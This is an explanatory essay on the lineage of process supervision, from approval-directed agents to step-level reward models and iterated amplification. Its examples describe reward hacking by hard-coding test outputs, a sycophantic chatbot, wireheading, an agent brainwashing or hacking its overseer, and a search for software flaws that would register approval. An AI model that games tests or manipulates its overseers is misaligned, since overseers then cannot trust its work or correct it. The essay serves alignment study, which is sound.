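# From approval-directed agents to step-level reward models: the lineage of process supervision

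## What it means to reward an action or an outcome

Process supervision means training an AI system, or choosing among its outputs, by judging the individual steps it takes towards a result. Outcome supervision means judging only the result. A teacher who marks every line of a pupil's working is supervising the process, while one who checks only the final answer is supervising the outcome.

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents that take whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly. Today "process supervision" usually refers to something narrower, in which a language model solves a maths problem line by line and a second model scores each line. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a shift in the field from supervising only outcomes to evaluating the reasoning itself. The two ideas share a vocabulary and some researchers, but how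 much else they share is less obvious and depends on what exactly is being rewarded.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent* takes an action in some state of an *environment*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks its action in each state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

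Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random, but over many episodes it settles on something like "on below 70, off above". No one labels switching the heater on at 65°F as a good action, and it earns no reward at the time. The reward comes later, when the room has warmed up, and training credits it to the earlier action.

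That passing back of credit is what separates the two training targets:

$$\text{Sum of rewards:}\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$\text{Approval:}\qquad \pi(s_t)=\arg\max_{a}\ r^{A}(s_t,a)$$

In the upper line, $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average total. In the lower line, $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, a rating of how good the action looks before its results are seen. This line has no sum over later steps, so each action is trained only on its own immediate reward. Researchers call this *myopic optimization*. The notation comes from *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025).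 The paper's own rule adds the environment's immediate reward to the approval.

A small example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the difference. An agent starts on one of the middle three squares in a column of five, moves up or down, and earns 1 for entering the bottom square and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest of the three squares, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the highest, so the agent moves down from all of them. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent counts only the next reward. It still moves down from the lowest of the three, but on the other two both moves are worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer either.

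An overseer who can see the whole column fixes this by rating "down" above "up" on every square. The agent still looks only one step ahead, so the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore define approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's future prospects. The drawback is that an agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see.

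Whether training rewards actions or outcomes depends on whether it credits early actions with later rewards, not on how often rewards arrive. The thermostat can earn a reward at every step while its training still maximizes the sum. However fine-grained the rewards are, an agent trained this way has a reason to use its early actions to set up later rewards.

### A language model that writes out its steps

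A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and there is more than one way to divide that text into actions. In the standard method of training on human preferences, Lambert explains, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action with a single reward, so there are no later rewards to discount.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses smaller actions. The model writes a solution as a series of lines, the last of which gives the final answer. Each line is a *reasoning step* and counts as one action. The state is the problem plus the steps so far, and the policy is the language model, which maps that state to a next step. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, so a program can check an answer by matching it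 against the reference.

In one of the problems, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model's final answer, 12, was correct, but its second step contained the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The two kinds of supervision label the solution as follows.

| Step | What the model wrote, in short | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
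|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| 2 | 2 days "in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | correct | incorrect |
| 3 | Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

In the outcome column, every step gets the same good label because the final answer, 12, matches the reference. For the process column, Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. Under their rule, every step before that one counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The last line is therefore incorrect even though its number is right, because the label marks whether the solution so far is sound.

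The model that wrote this solution was trained with feedback on final answers only. It generated many solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with the wrong final number, and the model trained on the rest. A solution like Tyrion's passes this filter despite its nonsense because the final number is right, so training makes the model more likely to write similar nonsense.

The example is weak evidence, since the researchers chose it for its badness (they call it "lemon-picked"), its arithmetic is sound, and its fault is arguably garbled English. But no check on the final answer could have caught that fault. Uesato and colleagues count such *trace errors*, mistakes in the reasoning behind a right answer, separately because a program can easily reject solutions with wrong answers but will miss bad reasoning that leads to a right one. Trace errors matter to a pupil who wants to know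 how to solve the problem, because that pupil is reading the solution for its steps.

A training run produces too many solutions for people to read them all, so a *reward model* usually judges them instead. This is a second model, trained to predict a judgment of the output of the model being trained. Researchers working on maths problems also call it a verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models (ORMs), which assess a complete line of reasoning, from process reward models (PRMs), which give feedback on each step.

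### Why an agent can game an outcome measure

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Suppose an agent writes programs and its reward is the number of tests each program passes. The agent can write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. This program earns the full reward but is useless on any input outside the tests. Farquhar and colleagues point to this possibility in one of their own experimental set-ups.

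The tests were only a proxy for what the designer wanted, which was a program that works. Ought, the organization that built the research assistant Elicit, makes the general argument in its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Designers cannot write down long-term goals in full, so they optimize measures that do not entirely separate things that seem good from things that are good. A weak system may never discover how to exploit this gap, but a capable one under enough pressure to score well will do so whenever that is easier than producing good results. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the score, Ought expects that this will eventually happen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already listed reward hacking among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning.

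A person who opened the hard-coded program would reject it in seconds, which is the simplest argument for looking at what the agent did as well as its score. Some tasks also have no usable score. Ought mentions forecasts over decades and policy questions, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. People do trust some work of this kind. Engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

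Rewarding individual steps does not by itself prevent gaming. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for making contact with the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again indefinitely, without ever trying to win. The bonus rewards a step, but its amount is fixed, so the agent can keep collecting it. An overseer who rated each touch in the context of the match would presumably soon stop approving. But overseers make mistakes, and a single action can exploit them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. Each reply earns a high rating on its own, without a long plan, so myopic training does not prevent this.

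Judging steps also takes expertise, since the judge has to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip's layout. A system can optimize measured power consumption and area without anyone understanding how it did so, whereas feedback on each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. That seems right, but it is hard to know whether a measure is complete. The hard-coded program shows how a test suite can look complete until something optimizes against it.

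### One name for two practices

"Process supervision" has meant at least two things: rating an agent's actions in the world, such as its recommendations to a user, and rating lines of written reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues treat rewarding reasoning steps and rewarding actions in the world as one idea. They note in a footnote that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, and that they refer to reasoning steps only because GSM8K contains no other kind. The definition does cover both, but the dangers differ a good deal. In their example of acting in the world, an assistant is rewarded for its users' total satisfaction and so may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action separately, the users' later satisfaction adds nothing to the reward for the nudge, so training does not reinforce the nudge for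 that effect. A step in a maths solution can mislead the reader or lead to a mistake in the next step, but while the model is writing the solution there is no user whose preferences it could shift and no sensor it could tamper with.

Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written steps need not represent how it reached its answer, because most of the computation may happen inside the network. A judge who approves a written step may therefore not be approving the process that produced it. Ought used "process-based" even more broadly, for whole systems that people build out of tasks small enough to understand and supervise one at a time.

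The practice of scoring actions one by one is older than Christiano's proposal. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a method in which people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. The main works since 2014 are these:

- 2014: Paul Christiano proposes approval-directed agents.
- 2016: Amodei and colleagues set out reward hacking as a research problem.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train agents in Atari games on human choices between stretches of play.
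- 2018: Christiano and colleagues describe amplification, a way to build a stronger overseer with the help of AI systems.
- 2020: Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues present decoupled approval, which separates the action a person rates from the action the agent carries out.
- 2021: Cobbe and colleagues introduce GSM8K and train verifiers on final answers.
- 2021: Wu and colleagues train a model to summarize whole books by way of summaries of their parts.
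- April 2022: Ought makes the general case for supervising process.
- November 2022: Uesato and colleagues compare process and outcome feedback on maths problems.
- 2023: Lightman and colleagues study step-level human feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.
- 2024: Wang and colleagues generate step labels automatically in *Math-Shepherd*.
- January 2025: Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic optimization with overseer approval.
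- 2025: Cui and colleagues derive step rewards from outcome labels in *PRIME*.
- October 2025: *A Survey of Process Reward Models* reviews how researchers build and use step scorers.
- May 2026: *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* presents step scorers that need neither step labels nor checked answers.
- August 2026: *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* surveys both kinds of reward model among other sources of feedback.

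## Approval-directed agents

In 2014, most writers on AI safety assumed that powerful machines would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to people. In *Approval directed agents*, a post that the reference site Arbital later hosted, Christiano suggested doing without the goals. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), whose training method uses approval, credit the idea to Christiano's 2014 work.

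### Arthur and Hugh

In Christiano's example, a human called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. Each time Arthur has to act, he estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually does nothing, because Arthur acts on predicted ratings without needing Hugh to give them.

A reader of Christiano's *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would differ from a copy of Hugh's mind running on a computer. Christiano answered that Arthur doesn't simulate Hugh any more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Both predict as well as they can, which even a weak system can do to some degree. Arthur would resemble a copy of Hugh only in the limit.

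In Christiano's proposal, an agent called Arthur relies on the foresight of Hugh, his human overseer. Hugh is supposed to rate one action above another whenever he expects it to have better consequences. In a game of chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate highest after thinking about it, which may not be the best one available.

Giving the imagined Hugh more time to think makes him a better judge, but Christiano worried that very long reflection could change a person's priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation. He preferred something closer to ordinary life, such as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. A programmer with a system that could assign probabilities to English sentences could ask it that question about every available action.

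### Overseeing a system smarter than the overseer

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh. If Hugh could not see the point of a brilliant chess move, he would rate it poorly, and Arthur would predict this and play something else. If Arthur cannot recognize the move as good, Hugh's better judgment is no help either. Christiano therefore puts the quality of the decisions at the minimum of the two abilities. That raises the question of why Hugh should not simply do the work himself, and Christiano has five answers:

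1. Hugh only takes part in a hypothetical rating process, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once and spend his actual time on the beach.
2. The hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for much longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself.
3. He can judge decisions at a very fine grain. In chess he might rate the program's choices about which lines of play to explore, and leave the final move alone. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh thinks hard about each one, the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh.
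4. He can use resources that the real Hugh lacks, such as powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
5. Hugh's abilities can grow as needed. Arthur can advise him, help him define a better overseer, or act as the overseer of a more powerful successor.

Hugh's free time on the beach is a reason to automate, but it does not make him a better judge. Extra time and resources do make him a better judge, but Arthur then has to predict the ratings of a Hugh nobody has observed. Judging at a fine grain is the closest of the five to what people now call process supervision, since Hugh judges the steps that led to a move instead of the move itself. Letting Arthur help with the oversight became the basis of amplification, Christiano's later method for building a stronger overseer.

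### What Christiano hoped to gain

A machine with the wrong goal may never correct it, because changing it would not serve that goal. Christiano thought that designers could lock in subtler mistakes the same way, for instance in a machine's starting assumptions about probability or how it treats infinite quantities. Approval-direction requires designers to settle much less in advance. When something unforeseen happens, the agent, Arthur, does whatever its overseer, Hugh, would approve of in that situation. Arthur can also change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve.

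About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano applied this to an agent that its user has firmly told to switch off, even though the agent estimates that it would serve the user better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the user would approve of its doing so. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*, and Christiano thought it would take little extra work to achieve, because the agent needs only to predict that people will want it to defer and does not need a theory of when to do so.

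Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and would give each proposal only a superficial look, Christiano predicted that the agent would be half-hearted and that someone would quickly notice the fault. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a motive to hide the error, since its designers would otherwise fix it. He acknowledged that an approval-directed agent might also conceal a mistake if Hugh approved of the actions that hid it.

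The remaining advantage is that the overseer needs to know less. To judge outcomes directly, an overseer might in principle have to evaluate the entire future, including societies that would seem very strange to us. Christiano illustrates judging an action instead with an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, using at least as much evidence and thinking time as the AI has. So the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. People could then start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together, provided that each overseer can recognize a real improvement.

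In *Act-based agents*, Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that do what the user would prefer them to do. All of these work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. He argued that they tolerate error well, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user does not want to die. He pictured the ideal behaviour surrounded by a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating the answer, where an agent that lands anywhere in the crater can be steered to the middle.

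Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, disagreed. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity called utility. If its version of utility differed from theirs, it might kill its users because doing so maximized its version. Christiano found this unconvincing because it would be a very bad prediction of a human being, and a capable predictor should at least be unsure about it. Ryan Carey separately argued in the same discussion that the crater argument works for an agent whose actions resemble the ones people normally take, but an agent that searches widely for the highest-scoring action can still choose a strange, extreme one that nobody foresaw.

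Carey's point seems the more serious of the two. Christiano's apathetic Hugh makes careless mistakes, which do little harm unless something seeks them out. Taking the action with the highest predicted rating does seek them out. If the predictor badly overrates one action in a million, Arthur will pick that action once his search is wide enough to include it.

### How Hugh should rate: the bridge

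The ratings can also go wrong. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose first that Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. The best action is to cross if the bridge will hold and to wait if it will collapse.

| Hugh's way of rating | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
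|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the other | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the other | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Small penalty for caution | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Small penalty for caution | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Arthur crosses under the all-or-nothing ratings because crossing is very probably the best action. A needless wait gets the same rating as a fatal fall, so a 1% risk of death hardly affects his choice. In the lower half of the table, Hugh still gives 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collapse, but he now gives 0.995 for waiting. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. He would cross only if he thought the chance of collapse was below 0.5%, so the rating for waiting determines how much risk he accepts.

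Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it. A lucky crossing then earns a low rating even though the bridge held, and Arthur gets full marks only for crossing when he knows the bridge is safe. Christiano recommended using both remedies. To judge this way, Hugh must understand what Arthur was thinking and set aside anything he knows that Arthur did not. Hindsight, listed above as one of the overseer's resources, can make the ratings worse if Hugh uses it carelessly.

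If Arthur could predict Hugh's answer exactly, ratings of 1 and 0 would be enough, and Arthur would just do what Hugh would have told him to do. Ratings between 0 and 1 matter because Arthur is uncertain about Hugh's answer.

### Approving of the thinking as well

To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run and which possibilities to explore. If he makes those choices to maximize the accuracy of his predictions, his internal reasoning is directed at a goal, which the design was meant to avoid. Christiano proposed making these internal choices approval-directed too, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly.

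This also offers some protection against Hugh's mistakes. Hugh might wrongly give a high rating to an action he does not understand, and an agent that maximizes his approval by any means might find and take that action. An internally approval-directed agent should not look for it, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Christiano's later post *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of an agent searching for unknown software flaws that would let it register maximal approval for itself. An overseer who could see that line of thought would reject it well before it produced an action.

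An approval-directed agent can't base every operation on what Hugh would approve of. Working out what Hugh would think itself involves moving data between a computer's registers, and if the agent had to work out whether he would approve of each move, it would never finish. Christiano accepted that the lowest levels just follow instructions or simple rules of thumb, as they do in a goal-directed machine.

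*Abstract approval-direction* gives a more exact version. Let $V(a)$ be the extent to which the overseer would consider action $a$ good on reflection. An agent could make every internal decision so as to raise $V(a)$ for its final action, or it could use a separate function $V_i$ for each internal decision $i$ to rank the options for that decision directly. Christiano preferred separate functions where feasible, but standard training tends to favor the single one. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts every internal part according to its effect on the final output. This can be described as a crude estimate of each $V_i$, but if the estimate is too crude, the system is in effect optimizing $V(a)$ throughout. He did not think even that would be disastrous, because the overseer's judgment of the final action would still be a check on internal errors.

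Having a person grade each line of a language model's written reasoning looks much like internal approval. But Christiano meant approval of the underlying computation, which the written reasoning may not represent.

### A version that someone could train

The 2014 post left open how Arthur would learn what Hugh approves of. Christiano even doubted that a search over black boxes, in which designers test a system's behaviour without understanding its insides, could produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind about that, and *Concrete approval-directed agents* takes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm as its starting point. It uses two learners, A and B, which receive scores between -1 and 1:

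1. The system asks A for an action. Nearly always, it carries the action out and moves on.
2. Occasionally, at random, it first asks B whether to challenge the action. If B does not challenge, the system carries the action out and B scores 0.
3. If B does challenge, a human operator reviews both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can consult other approval-directed agents while deciding. These assistants run under a stricter setting, in which B gets a chance to challenge every action.
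5. The operator gives A a score of 1 or -1 for the proposal, and gives B a score of 1 or -1 for the challenge.
6. The system drops the challenged action and asks A for a new one.

If $p$ is the probability that the operator will agree with a challenge, B's expected score is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ for challenging and 0 for staying silent, so B gains by challenging only when the operator is more likely than not to agree. A must commit to its proposal before the random draw, and training uses only the scored cases. A therefore learns to propose actions that would do well under review, even though reviews are rare.

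The system never carries out the proposal that the operator has just scored, so the proposal has no effects in the world that could influence the score. Only the operator's experience of reading the proposal can influence it.

Christiano wanted approval-directed agents to be able to do any task that people can automate by other methods, at a cost not much greater and in a way that the operator is happy with. For example, if a training method could produce a system that designs rockets because rockets help it to make paperclips, the same method should be able to produce an approval-directed rocket designer without the unwelcome side effects. Researchers now call the extra cost of the safer method its *alignment tax*.

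He thought success depended on a few uncertain conditions. The agents must be nearly as good at explaining an action as at choosing it. The operator, with help from other agents, must be able to judge those explanations as if she were as clever as the agents. And A must not be able to learn bad proposals that criticism cannot counter, such as ones that corrupt the operator's judgment as soon as she reads them. Explanations matter less when the operator can let the system perform the task and look at the result. They matter when she could not tell whether the task had succeeded, when it would take years, or when watching it would expose her to interference.

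Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this system immediately, which he considered unusual among proposals meant to work for very capable AI. He did not expect it to work well, and thought it would fall short of the best available performance in most domains. He gave the example of a drone, where training on how well it flies is much easier than building a system that can explain each motor command to a person. An earlier draft also had the operator pass everything from A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter. He removed this safeguard after realizing that A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter, which he said might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

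### Is approval just another goal?

Arthur always picks the action with the highest expected rating, so one might suspect that approval-direction is goal-direction under another name. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on the debate, Issa Rice identifies two doubts. One is that an agent trying to maximize approval will have the usual bad incentives, such as to trick the overseer. The other is that the best way to predict an overseer may be to build planning systems inside the agent, and these might eventually take control of the agent.

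The reply to the charge about incentives is that Arthur searches over single actions. If he searched over whole sequences of actions for the one that ended in the most approval, he might well find one that ends with a brainwashed Hugh. To reach that result one action at a time, he would need a chain of actions each of which Hugh would rate highly on its own, before any of the brainwashing had worked. Myopic optimization offers the same protection, and a later section covers the experiments on it.

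As Rice notes, the protection depends on what counts as one action. Moving a chess piece is a small action. Starting a program is also a single action, but the program might then carry out a plan that takes months. Christiano's remedy was to make the actions too small to contain a plan for seizing control. This is easy for an agent that outputs a few bits at a time, but much harder for one that people want to use for writing software.

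In *Act-based agents*, Christiano uses chess to show how preferences range from narrow to broad. A person can have preferences about single steps in the thinking that leads to a move, about the next move, about keeping a bishop, about winning, about the reputation of the research team or about living a fulfilling life. Approval-direction uses the narrow end of this range, but Christiano was unsure where along it the danger begins.

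His answer to the worry about planners inside the agent was weaker. He has accepted most of the argument that hard prediction problems, including predicting people, need something like planning. He hoped that internal approval would keep such planning visible to the overseer. In the 2014 post he had already called this probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

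### Manipulating the overseer

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) gave the clearest account of why approval-direction might help with manipulation. Demski starts from *wireheading*, in which an agent takes over the source of its own reward. In his description, a standard reinforcement learner predicts its reward and acts to increase it, so it has an incentive to hack whatever delivers the reward. He calls this the easy problem because it has a known solution. The designer can have the agent judge plans with its current utility function (the rule that scores outcomes). A plan to rewrite that function to give higher scores will usually score poorly under the current one.

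The hard problem appears when the utility function refers to a person, for example by scoring how much a human likes the plan, because the agent can then score well by manipulating that human. Approval-direction repeats the earlier move with a person in place of the function. The present Hugh judges a plan to brainwash him, and he objects to it, so the agent gains nothing from the approval he would give after being brainwashed.

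This is straightforward if Arthur has direct access to what the present Hugh would think. If Arthur has to learn approval from ratings that Hugh types in, future events matter again. Christiano describes a version in which Hugh can enter a rating for any earlier moment and any action, including actions that Arthur did not take. He expected a clever Arthur to work out that "approval" meant whatever Hugh would enter later, but not to try to influence that rating.

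A reader doubted this, and Christiano defended it with a numerical example. Suppose action X would cause Hugh to add 0.2 to all his ratings, while action Y is better and Hugh always rates it 0.1 above X. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives chooses X, since it gains 0.2 from the inflation and loses only 0.1. Arthur chooses Y because he compares the ratings that Hugh, in the same state, would give to both actions, and Y is rated higher whether or not Hugh's ratings are inflated.

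The defence has a gap, which Christiano acknowledged. For example, an unhacked Hugh might rate leaving him alone at 0.9 and hacking his mind at 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would rate leaving him alone at 0.1 and hacking at 1. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives would compare the 0.9 it gets for leaving Hugh alone with the 1 it gets after hacking him, and so would hack him. Arthur first has to estimate how likely it is that a hacked Hugh will be entering the ratings. If he puts that probability below about 47%, leaving Hugh alone has the higher expected rating. Above that, he hacks Hugh, which makes the belief true. As safeguards, Christiano put more weight on offering Arthur only a small set of actions, and on having Hugh rate each action as if it had not happened, than on Arthur's way of comparing actions.

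The training scheme with A and B prevents manipulation through an action's effects, because the system discards every action the operator scores. But she still has to view the proposals, and Christiano conceded that training would favour those that distort her judgment just by being viewed. He also acknowledged that some researchers considered this fatal to the idea. In the concrete proposal, he distinguished attacks the operator can recover from and attacks she cannot. The first kind includes lies that B or another assistant can expose. The second includes threats, and breaches of her computer that register approval before B can respond. Practice against slightly weaker systems should help with lies. He did not know how well any of this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

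### What the overseer does not know

Demski listed two problems with approval-direction. People have to trust a learned model of human judgment, and the agent has to compete with systems that plan ahead whether or not anyone understands the purpose of their plans.

The cap on Arthur's ability makes it harder to compete. Christiano wrote that all act-based agents share the drawback of having only as much foresight as the user, though he added that this was in some sense why they were robust. He hoped that users could stay not far behind their systems. It would be fine, for example, if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds. Users could also ask other act-based agents for help, or leave the judging to people they trusted. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, after which existing thinking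 about AI would be obsolete anyway.

People can tolerate slowness, but incomprehension is harder to deal with. Christiano has used the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseers can build it and see whether it works, which is outcome supervision, or they can refuse and give up everything the AI could do that they do not understand. The example of the boxes with the diamond seemed to offer a way out, since the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows, but a very capable AI already knows too much for an unaided person. Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer, so the case for approval-direction came to depend on amplification.

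In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, tried to separate the approval idea from amplification. He does not believe that amplification can produce very powerful systems, but he thinks the approval idea may be sound without it. He cites human pride as evidence. If Alex greatly admires someone who prizes honesty, he would love that person's praise and might be able to get it by faking honesty. But the plan repels him as soon as he thinks of it, because he imagines the person being appalled by it. This imagined overseer judges the plan before Alex can try it on the real one, as in Demski's account.

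Byrnes concludes that a generally intelligent mind can work this way, since some people sometimes do. He acknowledges that he offers no method for building such an AI. An AI might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned model of the overseer, and nobody knows how to ensure that the model stays accurate. One reader argued that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, there is no feedback to correct it.

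Pride also seems to govern only part of what people do. A physicist may conduct herself as her childhood hero would have wanted, even though he could not have understood her work. Imagining his approval keeps her honest about her results, but it cannot help her choose which theory to try next. An AI built on this pattern would still need another way to judge the physics, and if it relied on the success of its results, it would again face the incentives of outcome supervision.

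## Building a stronger judge by iterated amplification

An approval-directed agent like Arthur can't do better than the judgment it predicts, so a more capable Arthur needs a better judge than Hugh alone. In December 2014, Christiano suggested that Arthur could help Hugh.

He called this *bootstrapping*. A weak judge with plenty of time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then help oversee one that is slightly smarter again, and so on, until the available technology, rather than the judge, sets the limit. Suppose someone stops Arthur before he acts and asks Hugh, "How do you rate this action?" Hugh may consult another copy of Arthur before answering. He oversees that copy too, again with Arthur's help, so the definition recurses without end. In practice, designers would ask the real Hugh about a random sample of actions and train a model on his answers. Arthur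 would be a poor assistant at first, but as he learned, he would help Hugh judge better, which would in turn improve Arthur's training.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, describes an ideal form of this arrangement. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

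How well HCH works depends on how Hugh uses the machine. If he passes every question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies in which nobody does any work. One reader of the post described a better strategy, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up the rest. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture from three smaller results, and ask the machine for each of them. The copy working on one of those results might see a proof at once or split the problem again.

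Another reader asked what such a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person could work for one day and ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers to information. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

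HCH may also have more than one solution. The same reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. If every copy gives this answer, each is answering as Hugh would after consulting the machine, which is all the definition requires. Christiano agreed that this can happen when the chain of questions has no end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

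### From ALBA to iterated amplification

Nobody can run a tree of a billion Hughs, but ALBA, a training scheme Christiano proposed in 2016, approximates one by adding a little ability at a time. A person first trains an agent to take the actions that would get the best immediate feedback from that person. The agent's decisions are no better than the person's, but it makes them much faster. The person then consults many runs of the agent. Together they are slower than either alone but make better decisions, and this combination trains the next agent. In a 2017 restatement, Christiano imagined giving the person an hour per decision and letting them consult the agent thousands of times.

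He wanted this to cost little more than ordinary training, and gave an example of figures he would be happy with. Learning the reward and making the agent reliable in unfamiliar situations might add 10%. If the overseer costs a thousand times as much to run as the agent, but training calls on it only once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, oversight adds another 10%:

$$10\% + 0.01\% \times 1000 = 20\%$$

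Christiano also wrote code for ALBA and ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities to make himself specify exactly how the system would work. The notes to his code repository, *alba*, describe the system as theoretical and as having "a number of deal-breaking problems".

By 2018 Christiano was calling the general approach *iterated amplification*. Others often call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. When he arranged his essays into the sequence *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), he put approval-directed agents, bootstrapping and HCH, in that order, before the scheme itself. He introduced them as the intuitions behind the scheme and said they might matter more than the scheme itself. He chose this order in retrospect, but it is direct evidence that he saw amplification as growing out of approval-direction.

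### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the version that people most often cite. They write $H$ for the human expert, $X$ for the model and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the expert working with several copies of the model. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a question $Q$ from a large collection.
2. $H$ writes a sub-question that would help to answer $Q$, and a copy of $X$ answers it. This happens a fixed number of times.
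3. $H$ reads the sub-answers and combines them into an answer, $A$.
4. $X$ trains on the pair $(Q, A)$, so that it learns to give $A$ directly, without the sub-questions.
5. Return to the first step with the improved $X$.

Splitting the question and combining the answers is called *amplification*, because the expert and the copies of $X$ can together answer questions that $X$ alone cannot. Training $X$ to give the same answer directly is called *distillation*.

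A scaled-down version of one of the paper's tasks shows how this works. Eight boxes are numbered 1 to 8, and each contains a slip with the number of another box. The slips lead from 1 to 4, then to 2, 7, 5, 8, 3, 6 and back to 1. The expert can look inside one box at a time and will follow at most two or three slips. The question is which box you reach from box 1 after following four slips.

In the first round, $X$ has not been trained yet, so the expert works alone on short questions. For example, following two slips from box 1 leads to box 2, and following two slips from box 2 leads to box 5. $X$ trains on many such answers until it can answer any two-slip question by itself.

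In the second round, the expert answers the four-slip question by first asking $X$ where two slips lead from box 1. $X$ answers 2. The expert then asks where two slips lead from box 2, and $X$ answers 5, so the final answer is 5. $X$ trains on this and other four-slip answers until it can answer such questions without splitting them in half. The expert never followed four slips and relies entirely on $X$'s answers for both halves of the route.

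Every round doubles the distance, so five rounds are enough for any question of up to 63 slips. In the actual experiment, the arrangement of the slips varied, so $X$ had to learn to follow them rather than memorize where they led.

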